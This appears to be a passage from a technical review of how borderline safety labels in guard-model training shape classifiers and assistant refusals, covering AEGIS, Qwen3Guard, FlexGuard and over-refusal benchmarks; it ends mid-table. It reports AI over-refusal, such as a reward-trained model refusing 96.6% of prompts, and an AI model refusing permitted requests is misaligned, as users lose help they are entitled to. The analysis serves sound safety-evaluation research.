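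Many projects leave too little documentation for anyone else to judge their labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that found a third of text collections annotated for negation had no guidelines. They also found that teams treat many design choices as defaults and never write them down. One of their interviewees had to decide whether to remove the formatting from websites' terms of service before crowdworkers judged how clear the terms were. Keeping the formatting code made the text harder to read, but removing it hid which passages were in bold or small print.

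For safety labels, a useful record would include:

- the exact form, with its wording, question order, shortcuts and pre-filled answers
- the decision that each label serves, and what happens to items that nobody could settle
- whether raters gave opinions or applied a policy, and which disagreements the team accepted
- how the team chose its raters, how many items each one labelled, and whom it removed and why
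- every individual vote, with the time it took and its place in the session

The rule for unsettled items is easy to overlook because it often begins as a programmer's default. In the mental-health project, the system assumed the more dangerous answer whenever it couldn't establish a fact, which contributed to the extra blocks. The researchers showed the clinicians the downsides of this default and offered alternatives. The clinicians kept it, and the paper records that the researchers designed the rule and the clinicians agreed to it.

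## Turning borderline votes into training labels, and what the classifier learns

When collection ends, a team has several votes on each item, but most guard models train on only two labels. The team can count items that raters called borderline as unsafe (the strict mapping) or as safe (the permissive mapping), leave them out, keep them as a third class, or train on the votes themselves.

### What the mapping does to the data

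People labelled 29,048 of the examples in *AEGIS2.0*. Ghosh and colleagues report that the majority label was "safe" for 10,196 of them, "unsafe" for 15,012 and "Needs Caution" for 3,840. The share of unsafe examples depends on what the developer does with those 3,840:

| Treatment of "Needs Caution" | Examples | Unsafe examples | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe (permissive) | 29,048 | 15,012 | 51.7% |
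| Leave out | 25,208 | 15,012 | 59.6% |
| Count as unsafe (strict) | 29,048 | 18,852 | 64.9% |

The raters' votes are the same in every row, yet the unsafe share varies by 13 percentage points. By comparison, the largest difference between screen layouts in Kern and colleagues' experiment was about 7 points. Ghosh and colleagues trained only on the permissive version, so *AEGIS2.0* doesn't show how the choice of version affects a classifier.

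Suppose the training data contains many prompts like the novelist's question about detecting a poison, with 40% labeled "unsafe", 30% "borderline" and 30% "safe". A well-trained classifier gives such a prompt a score close to the share of similar examples that count as unsafe. That share is 0.40 under the permissive mapping, 0.70 under the strict one, and 0.57 if the borderline examples are dropped. With a threshold of 0.5, the novelist gets an answer only under the permissive mapping.

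Annotators might label 98% of requests for help poisoning a named neighbour "unsafe" and 1% "borderline". The classifier's score would then be 0.98 if "borderline" is mapped to "safe" and 0.99 if it is mapped to "unsafe", so the mapping would make no difference to the decision.

Real classifiers don't separate kinds of prompt this neatly, so the overall balance of the data can also affect their decisions. Qwen Team compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples to one with twice as many safe ones. Training on the second set made the model more permissive, changing its verdict on some borderline test items from "unsafe" to "safe".

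### Voting first or mapping first

Suppose seven raters judge the novelist's prompt. Three say "unsafe", two say "safe" and two say "borderline". If the team takes the most common label before mapping the borderline votes, the prompt is labelled unsafe. If it applies the permissive mapping first, the two borderline votes count as safe, and the prompt is labelled safe by four votes to three. The strict mapping can reverse a label in the other direction, from safe to unsafe, if three raters say "safe" and the other four split evenly between "unsafe" and "borderline".

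It takes at least seven raters for the order of mapping and voting to reverse an item's label without a tie at either stage. With three raters, the more typical number, the order matters only if each rater chooses a different label. Then the permissive mapping makes the item safe by two votes to one, the strict mapping makes it unsafe by two votes to one, and voting first gives a tie. If raters were equally likely to choose each of the three labels, they would split this way 22% of the time. The borderline label exists for such items, so the tie rule deserves as much thought as the mapping.

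Ghosh and colleagues vote among the three labels first and map the result afterwards. They report breaking ties at random when they count harm categories, but they don't describe a tie rule for the safety label.

Harm categories create a similar problem. If five raters choose "violence", "threat", "criminal planning", "safe" and "safe", the most common answer is "safe", although three of the five chose a harm category. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by merging all harm categories into "unsafe" before the vote.

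Teams also have to decide which text a label applies to. The raters for *AEGIS2.0* judged whole conversations, but the classifier needed separate labels for prompts and replies. If a conversation was safe, Ghosh and colleagues labelled both parts safe. If it was unsafe, they labelled the prompt unsafe and had three language models vote on the reply, because it might have been a refusal. When they instead copied the conversation's label to the reply, the classifier's F1 on replies fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on one benchmark and from 0.789 to 0.521 on another. A classifier trained that way learns to treat polite refusals as unsafe, because many of them follow a harmful prompt and are given the conversation's unsafe label.

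### An early test of both mappings

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, the first version of the project, did train a classifier under each mapping. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard twice on 11,000 examples, once with "Needs Caution" counted as unsafe and once as safe. They tested both versions on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, on ToxicChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and on their own test set.

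Besides F1, they report the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve shows how precision changes with recall as the threshold moves. The area is 1 if every unsafe item scores above every safe one, and it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

| Model | OpenAI set: area | OpenAI set: F1 | ToxicChat: area | ToxicChat: F1 | Aegis set: area | Aegis set: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
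| Llama Guard before fine-tuning | 0.845 | 0.76 | 0.664 | 0.58 | 0.930 | 0.62 |
| Strict | 0.844 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.64 | 0.941 | 0.85 |
| Permissive | 0.847 | 0.77 | 0.703 | 0.68 | 0.941 | 0.76 |

The strict and permissive models have almost the same areas under the curve on all three datasets, but their F1 scores differ by up to 0.09, and neither model has the higher F1 on every dataset. We would expect this if the mapping changed the operating point but left the ranking of items roughly unchanged.

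For example, suppose two classifiers both rank ten prompts perfectly from most to least dangerous, but one flags the top seven and the other flags the top four. On a test set where the top four are labeled unsafe, the first classifier has a precision of 4/7 and an F1 of 0.73, while the second has an F1 of 1. On a test set where the top seven are labeled unsafe, the F1 scores swap. The area under the curve is 1 for both classifiers on both test sets.

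A better ranking would probably have raised the area under the curve and should have helped on more than one dataset. But two classifiers with equal areas can rank individual items differently, so the evidence is only suggestive. The argument also assumes that borderline items lie between safe and unsafe ones. If raters often chose "Needs Caution" because they lacked context, the strict mapping teaches the classifier to flag a different kind of item, such as short, ambiguous messages, which could change the ranking.

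The first row of the table shows an even clearer case of a moved operating point. On the Aegis test set, fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.85 under the strict mapping but raised the area only from 0.930 to 0.941. Llama Guard already ranked these items well but flagged too few of them. A lower threshold might have achieved much of the F1 gain without new labels.

The strict model's lead on that test set is harder to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues don't say how they scored the 148 items labeled "Needs Caution". The set also contains 639 unsafe items and 412 safe ones. They probably scored the 148 the same way for both models. Scoring each model by its own mapping would have made 66% of the items unsafe for the strict model and 53% for the permissive one, and the areas would probably have differed, because the area tends to be larger when more of the items are unsafe.

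The strict model's higher F1 suggests that the borderline items counted as unsafe. Under that scoring, a permissive model that had learned its training labels perfectly would miss all 148 items and have an F1 of 0.90. If the items counted as safe, a strict model that had learned its labels perfectly would wrongly flag all 148 and also have an F1 of 0.90. The scoring rule can therefore lower such a model's F1 by 0.10, about as much as the gap between the two real models.

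The mapping hardly mattered for clearly dangerous prompts. In a separate test of 100 such prompts, the strict model flagged all of them and the permissive model flagged 98.

### Leaving items out

Dropping borderline items removes the labels that raters were least sure of. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a related method used for Alibaba's guard model. The developers merged training data from many sources, relabelled everything by one standard, and found examples whose label flipped between safe and unsafe. They removed some of these, about 10% of the data, to give the model a more consistent target. They call the step critical but don't report how the model would have performed without it.

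These were conflicts between datasets, not votes for a borderline label, but the two probably overlap, since a prompt that one project labels safe and another labels unsafe is likely to be borderline.

If a team drops borderline items, it loses control over where the classifier draws the line. Suppose severity runs from −2 to 2, and the team removes everything between −0.5 and 0.5. A classifier that draws its line at −0.4 fits the remaining data as well as one that draws it at 0.4. Users will still send prompts from the gap, and how the classifier labels the novelist's prompt will depend on chance details of training. If the team also drops borderline items from its test set, its metrics won't reveal the problem.

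Dropping makes more sense for items that nobody could judge, such as garbled text, provided that raters marked them separately from moderately harmful ones.

### Training on vote shares

A team with several votes per item can train on the share of raters who chose each label. Classifiers usually learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. If q is the target and p is the classifier's score, then

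loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

An ordinary label q is 0 or 1, so the loss keeps falling as the classifier's score p approaches that value. When q is a vote share, the loss is lowest when p equals q. If six out of ten raters call a prompt unsafe, training therefore pushes the score toward 0.6. Listing the prompt six times as unsafe and four times as safe has the same effect.

Training on majority labels pushes a classifier's scores closer to 0 or 1 than the share of raters who would call a prompt unsafe. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of calling a type of prompt unsafe. The majority label will be "unsafe" for 65% of such prompts with three raters per item, 71% with seven, and nearly all of them with a very large number. Adding raters and then taking a majority vote therefore removes more of the disagreement from the labels. This is a problem if someone wants to read a score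 of 0.6 as "about 60% of people would object". It may not matter for blocking, because the order of the scores stays the same and the developer can adjust the threshold.

Training on vote shares still requires a rule for mapping borderline votes. If four raters say "unsafe", three say "borderline" and three say "safe", the target is 0.4 under the permissive mapping, which counts borderline as safe, and 0.7 under the strict one, which counts it as unsafe. Counting each borderline vote as half gives 0.55, but this treats borderline items as moderately harmful regardless of what the raters meant.

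The team can postpone deciding whether borderline counts as unsafe by training on the share of votes each label received. The classifier then gives separate probabilities for "unsafe", "borderline" and "safe". A strict platform can add the probabilities for "unsafe" and "borderline", and a permissive one can use only the one for "unsafe". This takes little extra work if the team has kept the individual votes, although three votes give only a rough estimate of an item's true shares.

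There is little direct evidence that vote shares improve safety classifiers. The closest test comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained versions of one language model to give graded scores. For one version, they made up the grades. Each safe example received a random target averaging 20 out of 100, and each unsafe example received one averaging 80. For another version, a language model scored each example for severity using a written rubric, and the researchers adjusted the scores to fit the original labels. These are the average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, over three positions of the line between safe and unsafe:

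| Training target | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random grades based on the two labels | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Severity scores from a rubric, adjusted | 77.9 | 77.7 |

The random grades made no real difference for prompts and lowered the results for replies. Rater votes could still help, because unlike random grades they contain information about which items are borderline. The severity scores helped a great deal, but they record how harmful an item is, while vote shares record how many raters objected. A joke in poor taste, for example, could divide raters evenly without being moderately harmful.

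The original "safe" and "unsafe" labels also strongly influenced the adjusted scores. Ding and colleagues rescaled the scores of safe examples to between 0 and 40 and those of unsafe examples to between 40 and 100. If the language model gave the novelist's prompt 60, its final score would be 24 if the original label was "safe" and 76 if it was "unsafe". This means one team's mapping can carry over into another team's graded labels. Part of the training data came from *AEGIS2.0*, and if the researchers used its permissive labels, no "Needs Caution" example could score above 40, however harmful the language model rated it.

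### Keeping a third class

Qwen3Guard is the best-documented guard model with a third class, "controversial". Its developers had few examples of such content, so they assigned the label automatically. They split their training data in half and trained two models on the first half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one became strict and the other loose. Both models then judged the second half. The developers labeled an item "controversial" if the models disagreed and kept a definite label if they agreed. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that no model judged its own training data.

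Qwen Team's account of this step is inconsistent. In the preliminary experiments, more safe examples made a model more permissive, but the described procedure trains the strict model on extra safe examples and the loose model on extra unsafe ones. The names are probably swapped. If so, the mistake doesn't affect which items became controversial, because the two models disagree on the same items whichever one is called strict, but it could mislead a team that tries to copy the method.

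The procedure also doesn't quite match the label's definition. It finds items near a model's decision boundary, which aren't always the items whose harmfulness depends on context. A question about gambling might be fine for an adult and unsuitable for a child, but if both models classify it as safe with high confidence, it won't be labeled controversial.

To test the label, Qwen Team trained its 4-billion-parameter model with and without it. The version with the label can run in strict mode or in loose mode, which correspond to the strict and permissive mappings. The table gives some of the F1 scores, with averages calculated from the full results:

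| Benchmark | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation set (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts) | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| Average of seven prompt sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| HarmBench (replies) | 87.2 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 (replies) | 86.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
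| Average of seven reply sets | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

One mode produces large gains on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, and the other produces a large gain on Aegis. Neither mode beat the model without the label on Aegis 2.0 prompts, Aegis 2.0 replies or HarmBench replies. On two more of the fourteen benchmarks, the better mode only matched that model.

For prompts, using either mode on every benchmark does not improve the average, but choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises it to 89.4. The same choice helps less for replies, where the average is 83.4. Qwen Team suggests that benchmarks differ more on prompts than on replies because some are designed to let a doubtful prompt through and rely on the chatbot to reply safely, while others are designed to stop it at the start.

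In its main comparison with other guard models, Qwen Team also chose the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the test results. Scored this way, the 8-billion-parameter model averages 90.0 on English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for its closest competitor, PolyGuard. With a single mode throughout, it would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), below PolyGuard. The competitors had only one setting each.

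A developer who knows how strict a product should be can choose a mode in advance, so the flexibility is useful. But the experiment doesn't show that this flexibility requires a third label. Tuning a two-label model's threshold for each benchmark might achieve the same thing, and Qwen Team doesn't report that comparison.

### A third label or an adjustable threshold

A tuned threshold should do about as well, because changing the balance of the training data mostly raises or lowers a model's scores, which is similar to moving its threshold. The items on which the strict and loose models disagree should therefore be roughly those that one ordinary model would score in the middle, for example between 0.3 and 0.7. A developer could get roughly the same three groups by giving a two-label model two thresholds.

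Ding and colleagues provide a partial test. At each of the three lines between safe and unsafe in their benchmark, they ran the larger Qwen3Guard model in both of its modes, and they also ignored the modes and tuned a threshold on a separate validation set. The first row below uses whichever mode did better for each line, and all figures are average F1 scores over the three lines:

| Method | Prompts | Replies |
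|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, better mode for each line | 73.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned threshold | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| BingoGuard, tuned severity level | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5, written rules for each line | 73.3 | 77.4 |
| Doubao-1.8, written rules for each line | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| FlexGuard, tuned threshold on a 0–100 score | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The threshold did slightly better than the modes on prompts and slightly worse on replies. The modes had a small advantage because those in the first row were chosen using the test results. The threshold was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers calculated the score only from the model's relative weighting of "safe" and "unsafe" and ignored the weight it gave to "controversial". Because this model was trained with the third label, the comparison doesn't show how a model trained with only two labels would have done.

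Tuning can also go wrong. For Llama Guard 3 at the strictest line, the tuned threshold gave an F1 of 66.67 on both prompts and replies. Half the items are unsafe at that line, so a filter that flagged everything would get the same score. At the middle line, where 37.5% of the items are unsafe, flagging everything would give an F1 of 54.55. WildGuard, another guard model, got that same score on replies after tuning, down from 77.54 with its default setting. A team that tunes a threshold for F1 should compare the result with the score for flagging everything and with the score for the default threshold.

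FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues built, has the best results in the table. It gives each item a score from 0 to 100, and the platform chooses the cutoff. It may lead partly because its training scores and the benchmark's labels use the same kind of severity rubric. Its lead mostly disappears on older benchmarks with two labels, where it averaged 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode, and 88.3 on replies, against 87.6.

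The average scores of the other five methods are within about four points of each other on prompts and two points on replies, so accuracy gives a developer little reason to choose a third label. The choice can depend on practical matters. A third label is easy to explain to customers and needs no validation data, but it allows only two settings. A developer can set a threshold anywhere, but needs labelled examples from the product to set it well.

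### The same records under two standards

The standard behind a test set can also change which classifier looks best. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, collected records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and human experts marked each record as safe or unsafe and flagged the ambiguous ones. The researchers then relabelled the ambiguous records twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. This gave them two versions of the same 1,476 safety records. These are the F1 scores of some of the models that judged them:

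| Model | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 | 74.9 |
| ShieldAgent | 86.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 73.2 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 62.9 | 71.2 |

Claude has the highest F1 of these models on the strict labels and the fourth highest on the lenient ones, while GPT-4.1 moves from third to first. Their order also reverses on plain accuracy, where Claude falls from 83.5% to 74.1% and GPT-4.1 rises from 78.2% to 90.0%, so F1's dependence on how many items are unsafe doesn't explain the reversal. A buyer who saw only one version of the benchmark could choose the wrong model for their policy.

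Gemini's accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points between the two versions. If Gemini gave the same verdicts both times, at least one record in seven must have a different label under the two standards.

These models are now old, but the method Luo and colleagues used to adapt them is still relevant. Their system selects representative records, about a tenth of the dataset, and has the model write out the reasoning that leads to each correct label. For each new record, it then shows the model the three most relevant examples. With this help, GPT-4.1 scored 86.6 on the strict labels and 91.5 on the lenient ones, and Gemini scored 92.2 and 89.6. The gap between the strict and lenient scores shrank from 8.1 points to 4.9 for GPT-4.1 and from 8.3 to 2.6 for Gemini. So a modest number of examples labelled by a new standard can shift a model towards that standard without retraining. Luo and colleagues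 warn that mistakes in the examples reduce the benefit.

### Putting the line in the instructions

Several recent guard models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, let the developer supply a written policy when the model runs. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a demanding test in which the model receives several policies at once and must classify a text correctly under all of them. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of five policies would pass only 59% of the time if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI reports that its safeguard models did better on this test than GPT-5, but that result doesn't show that they draw the line precisely under any single policy.

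Shieldstral, a guard model from Mistral, answers one yes-or-no question about each text. According to the model description on FriendliAI, the developer can adjust the line between yes and no by setting the tolerance to strict, moderate or lenient in the instructions.

*YuFeng-XGuard* combines both kinds of adjustment. The model gives a risk category with a confidence score, which a platform can compare with a threshold. It also accepts new rules that add a category or change the scope of an existing one. To teach it to follow such rules, the developers had a language model write rules for existing examples, so that the correct label depended on the rule. The operator of a writing tool could add a rule that permits forensic detail in fiction. Unlike a change in threshold, this would help the novelist without loosening the policy on other questions about poison.

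A developer can't tell from a guard model's prompt whether its training labels counted "Needs Caution" items as safe or unsafe. The best model in *AEGIS2.0* had "Needs Caution" among the categories in its prompt, but it trained on labels that counted such items as safe. NVIDIA's later guard model includes "Needs Caution" in its prompt's list of unsafe categories, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, which suggests a strict mapping but doesn't establish that the training data used one.

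Developers can use borderline votes to check whether a guard model's strict and lenient settings work. They can run the model at each setting on items that most raters called borderline and count how many it blocks. A strict setting should block most of these items and a lenient one should allow most of them, while verdicts on the clear items stay the same. If the blocked share hardly changes, the word "lenient" in the instructions is having little effect, and the mapping from borderline votes to training labels may still determine whether the novelist's request is blocked.

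## How borderline labels change what a model refuses

A borderline label can lead to a refusal in two ways. A guard model trained on the label can block a novelist's question about poisons before it reaches the assistant. The label can also shape the assistant during training, so that it declines the question without any filter. A developer can often undo the first kind of refusal by adjusting the guard model's threshold, but undoing the second usually takes more training.

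Users can't always tell whether a classifier blocked their request or the model refused it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged blocks by a provider's classifier separately from refusals that the model wrote, because nothing a user says earlier in the conversation can change such a block. A developer who saw only the combined total might retrain the model when most of the refusals came from the classifier.

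### Blocking requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, 400 are borderline and 9,500 are safe. Under the permissive mapping, a perfect classifier blocks 100 requests. Under the strict mapping it blocks 500, and four-fifths of those are borderline.

Whether the extra 400 blocks are worthwhile depends on why people send the requests. If 90% of the borderline requests come from people with harmless purposes, the strict mapping blocks 40 requests from people with harmful purposes and 360 from everyone else. That might be acceptable for questions about nerve agents, but probably not for questions about crime fiction.

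Real classifiers also block some safe requests by mistake. A 1% false alarm rate adds 95 blocks under either mapping, and the rate would have to pass 4% before these mistakes outnumbered the 400 borderline blocks. With traffic like this, a team worried about over-refusal may gain more from reconsidering the mapping than from building a more accurate classifier. If only 40 requests were borderline, the team might gain more from the more accurate classifier.

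### Rewarding refusals during training

Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a high reward. The team compared two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 for a "safe" verdict and 0 for any other, including "controversial". The hybrid reward was another model's helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals.

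These are the results when the model answered without writing out its reasoning first. Two other models judged safety:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Refusals | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Hybrid reward | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

With reasoning, the refusal rates were similar after training: 95.2% for the guard-only reward and 6.2% for the hybrid.

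The guard-only reward would probably have produced mass refusals whether "controversial" answers counted as safe or unsafe, so the label probably doesn't explain the 96.6% refusal rate. A refusal is almost always safe, so it gets a reward of 1. If an answer has a 10% chance of an unsafe verdict, answering gets 0.9 on average. Counting "controversial" answers as safe would raise the reward for some borderline answers, but to no more than 1, so answering could at best match refusing. All the training prompts were also harmful, so the model never practised on harmless questions.

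The hybrid reward changes this calculation. Suppose a safe, useful answer scores 0, an unsafe one −10 and a refusal −5. Answering then scores higher on average than refusing if the chance of an unsafe verdict is below one half.

The two rewards differ in whether they credit helpfulness and whether they penalise refusal, and either difference could explain the results. Qwen Team also doesn't say whether the hybrid reward treated "controversial" answers as unsafe, so the mapping may not have changed. *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of AI search agents, gives some support to the helpfulness explanation. On 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, an agent trained without a helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often as one trained with one.

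The refusal rates in the table are not over-refusal rates either. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and Qwen Team doesn't say which prompts the rates cover. If the model answered each prompt once, the rates can't cover only the benign ones, because no whole number of refusals out of 210 rounds to 5.3% or 96.6%. If they cover all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model refused at least 2,134, including at least 134 benign ones (64%). The hybrid model would have refused about 117, which could include more than half of the benign prompts or none of them. If the rates cover only harmful prompts, they don't measure over-refusal.

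The two judges nearly agreed about the guard-only model but differed by almost 12 percentage points on the hybrid. Refusals are easy to grade, but judges are more likely to disagree about whether an answer that engages with a harmful prompt is safe.

### Turning labels into preferences

Labels can also determine which of two responses an assistant learns to prefer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes such pairs. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For a safe prompt, the preferred response is a safe answer and the rejected one is a refusal written from a template. If the novelist's prompt is labeled safe, the pair trains the assistant not to refuse her. If it is labeled harmful, the preferred response may well be a refusal.

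To measure the effect of the borderline label, a researcher could train the same assistant twice on the same data, changing only whether borderline items count as safe or unsafe, then compare how often the two versions refuse harmless prompts. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Qwen Team trained its guard model with and without the "controversial" label, but tested only how well the model classified text.

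Lyu and Rahmani (2026) ran the closest test in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, keeping the pairs of responses fixed and varying the labels. A language model recorded features of each prompt, such as its topic, whether it had a fictional framing and whether it asked for a specific method. Eight written rules then turned these features, and a few features of the response, into a verdict. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

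The novelist's prompt has a sensitive topic and a fictional framing. Which response is preferred depends on whether the language model classifies the prompt as a request for a specific method or a list of steps. If it doesn't, an informative answer counts as helpful and a refusal as unjustified. If it does, the answer counts as harmful and the refusal as justified, so the preference reverses. If she asked her question without mentioning the novel, no rule would cover either response, and the pair would drop out of the training data.

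Lyu and Rahmani trained an assistant on 465 pairs, using labels based on a single reading of each prompt. They trained a control assistant on the same pairs, but its labels came from a separate reading of the prompt alongside each response. Before this training, the assistant refused 45.19% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Over five training runs, the first assistant refused an average of 40.82%, which was 2.99 percentage points lower than the control, with no detectable difference between the two on toxic prompts. The result suggests that labels alone can change over-refusal, but the effect was small, Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory, and the two sets of labels also differed on cases that weren't borderline.

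### What over-refusal benchmarks count

The best-known test of over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts. Newer sets include FalseReject, EvoRefuse and PHTest. Jordan found that current commercial models answer nearly everything in the older sets, so those sets no longer distinguish well between these models.

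Smaller models still refuse many safe prompts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), three versions of a model refused 8.0 to 9.6% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports much worse results for Qwen2.5-3B, which fully answered only 24.0% of the safe prompts after ordinary safety training and 35.6% after the paper's method.

These figures are risky to compare because researchers treat partial refusals differently. XSTest's original scheme labels responses as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and *Beyond Refusal Patterns* uses all three labels. For another model, LRC-4B, the new method lowered full refusals from 41.2% to 38.0%, while full compliance stayed at about 49%. Most of the improvement therefore came from full refusals becoming partial ones. The improvement is about 3 points if only full refusals count as refusals, but almost zero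 if partial refusals count too.

Many researchers use only two labels. The grader in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* had to mark a response as a refusal if it gave a polite explanation that redirected the user. Hashemzadeh and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it opens like one, whatever follows. They added this measure because their safety score treats polite refusals as safe and so can't detect over-refusal. *SafeSearch* describes a response that declined a request but offered safe ways to achieve an impressive visual effect. It calls the response arguably informative and helpful, but OR-Bench's grading instructions classified it as a refusal.

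Jordan's two judge models labelled each response as complied, partial, refused or clarify, based on what the user received. An answer to the same question from a different angle counted as "complied", but an offer to do a different task counted as "refused". Jordan labelled 100 responses by hand and, on the 89 where the two models agreed, matched their label 91% of the time. In seven of the eight disagreements, the models marked the assistant as having declined and Jordan marked it as having complied, so automatic grading may overstate refusals slightly.

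Suppose an assistant tells the novelist, "I can't help with undetectable poisons, but I can explain how a laboratory investigates a suspicious death", and then explains this well. She has received what she asked for, but the methods would probably disagree about it:

| Grading method | Available labels | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest's original scheme | Full compliance, partial refusal, full refusal | Partial refusal |
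| *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* | Comply, refusal | Refusal |
| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | Refusal or not, based on the opening | Refusal |
| Jordan | Complied, partial, refused, clarify | Complied |

The choice of prompts also affects over-refusal figures. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) calculates over-refusal from XSTest's 250 safe prompts alone, which avoids the uncertainty in Qwen Team's figures. In its method, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) counts a prompt as having triggered over-refusal if Qwen3Guard labels it "unsafe" or the borderline "controversial". Counting only "unsafe" would give fewer such prompts. For its final evaluation, the paper uses a different judge and each benchmark's own rules.

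A single refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses the right things. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three matched protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stayed the same and only the target protein changed. Benign targets were human proteins, borderline ones came from dangerous pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and dual-use ones came from toxins or the most tightly controlled organisms.

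Outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. The researchers used Youden's J to measure how well each model told the levels apart. It is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged but useful answers to dual-use prompts, which a two-label grader can't record. That measurement problem remains, though the ranking is probably out of date because the models date from May 2026 or earlier.

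### Grading the answer

So far, most of these decisions have depended on a label for the request. OpenAI's alternative is to judge what the assistant writes. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, point out that a model trained to refuse requests that show bad intent may answer a dangerous question in full if the wording seems innocent. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, but refused to give the same information when the prompt was worded slightly more suspiciously.

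Their method first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response then earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, and a borderline one scores something in between. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal. With invented scores, four replies to the novelist might earn:

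| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a poison that standard tests miss | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Explains in general how laboratories detect poisons | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Declines and recommends books on forensic science | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen Team's guard-only reward would probably have given the last three replies the same score. Multiplying safety by helpfulness gives the general explanation the highest score, and nobody has to decide whether the novelist's request is borderline. Someone still has to define a borderline answer, though. Multiplying can also reward a small violation, since a reply with a safety score of 0.9 and perfect helpfulness would score 0.90, more than the fully safe explanation.

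To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, but Yuan and colleagues think these failures were milder.

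This is good evidence for the whole training method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grading safety on a scale, because the training examples and the reward changed together. The evaluation also still sorted answers into two categories. The automatic grader had to label borderline answers safe or unsafe, and the researchers reduced the reviewers' four-point ratings to two by counting "borderline safe" as safe and "borderline unsafe" as unsafe.

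The method works best when an answer can leave out the dangerous part and still be useful. Jordan's results suggest that this is often possible. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for instructions, code or other usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models always complied with 263 of them.

### Four actions in practice

A guard model can also choose what kind of help a user gets. He et al. trained JudiAct to choose among JudiBench's four actions and tested how its choices changed the answers users would receive. For "allow", the user got the assistant's normal answer. For "warn", the assistant was instructed to give limited help with precautions. For "review" and "refuse", the user got fixed messages. Guard models with two labels could only allow or refuse.

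These are some of the results when the guard model acted before the assistant answered. The first column averages nine safety benchmarks, and the others give accuracy on the two halves of XSTest:

| Guard model | Average of nine benchmarks | XSTest, safe prompts | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 96.4% | 75.0% |
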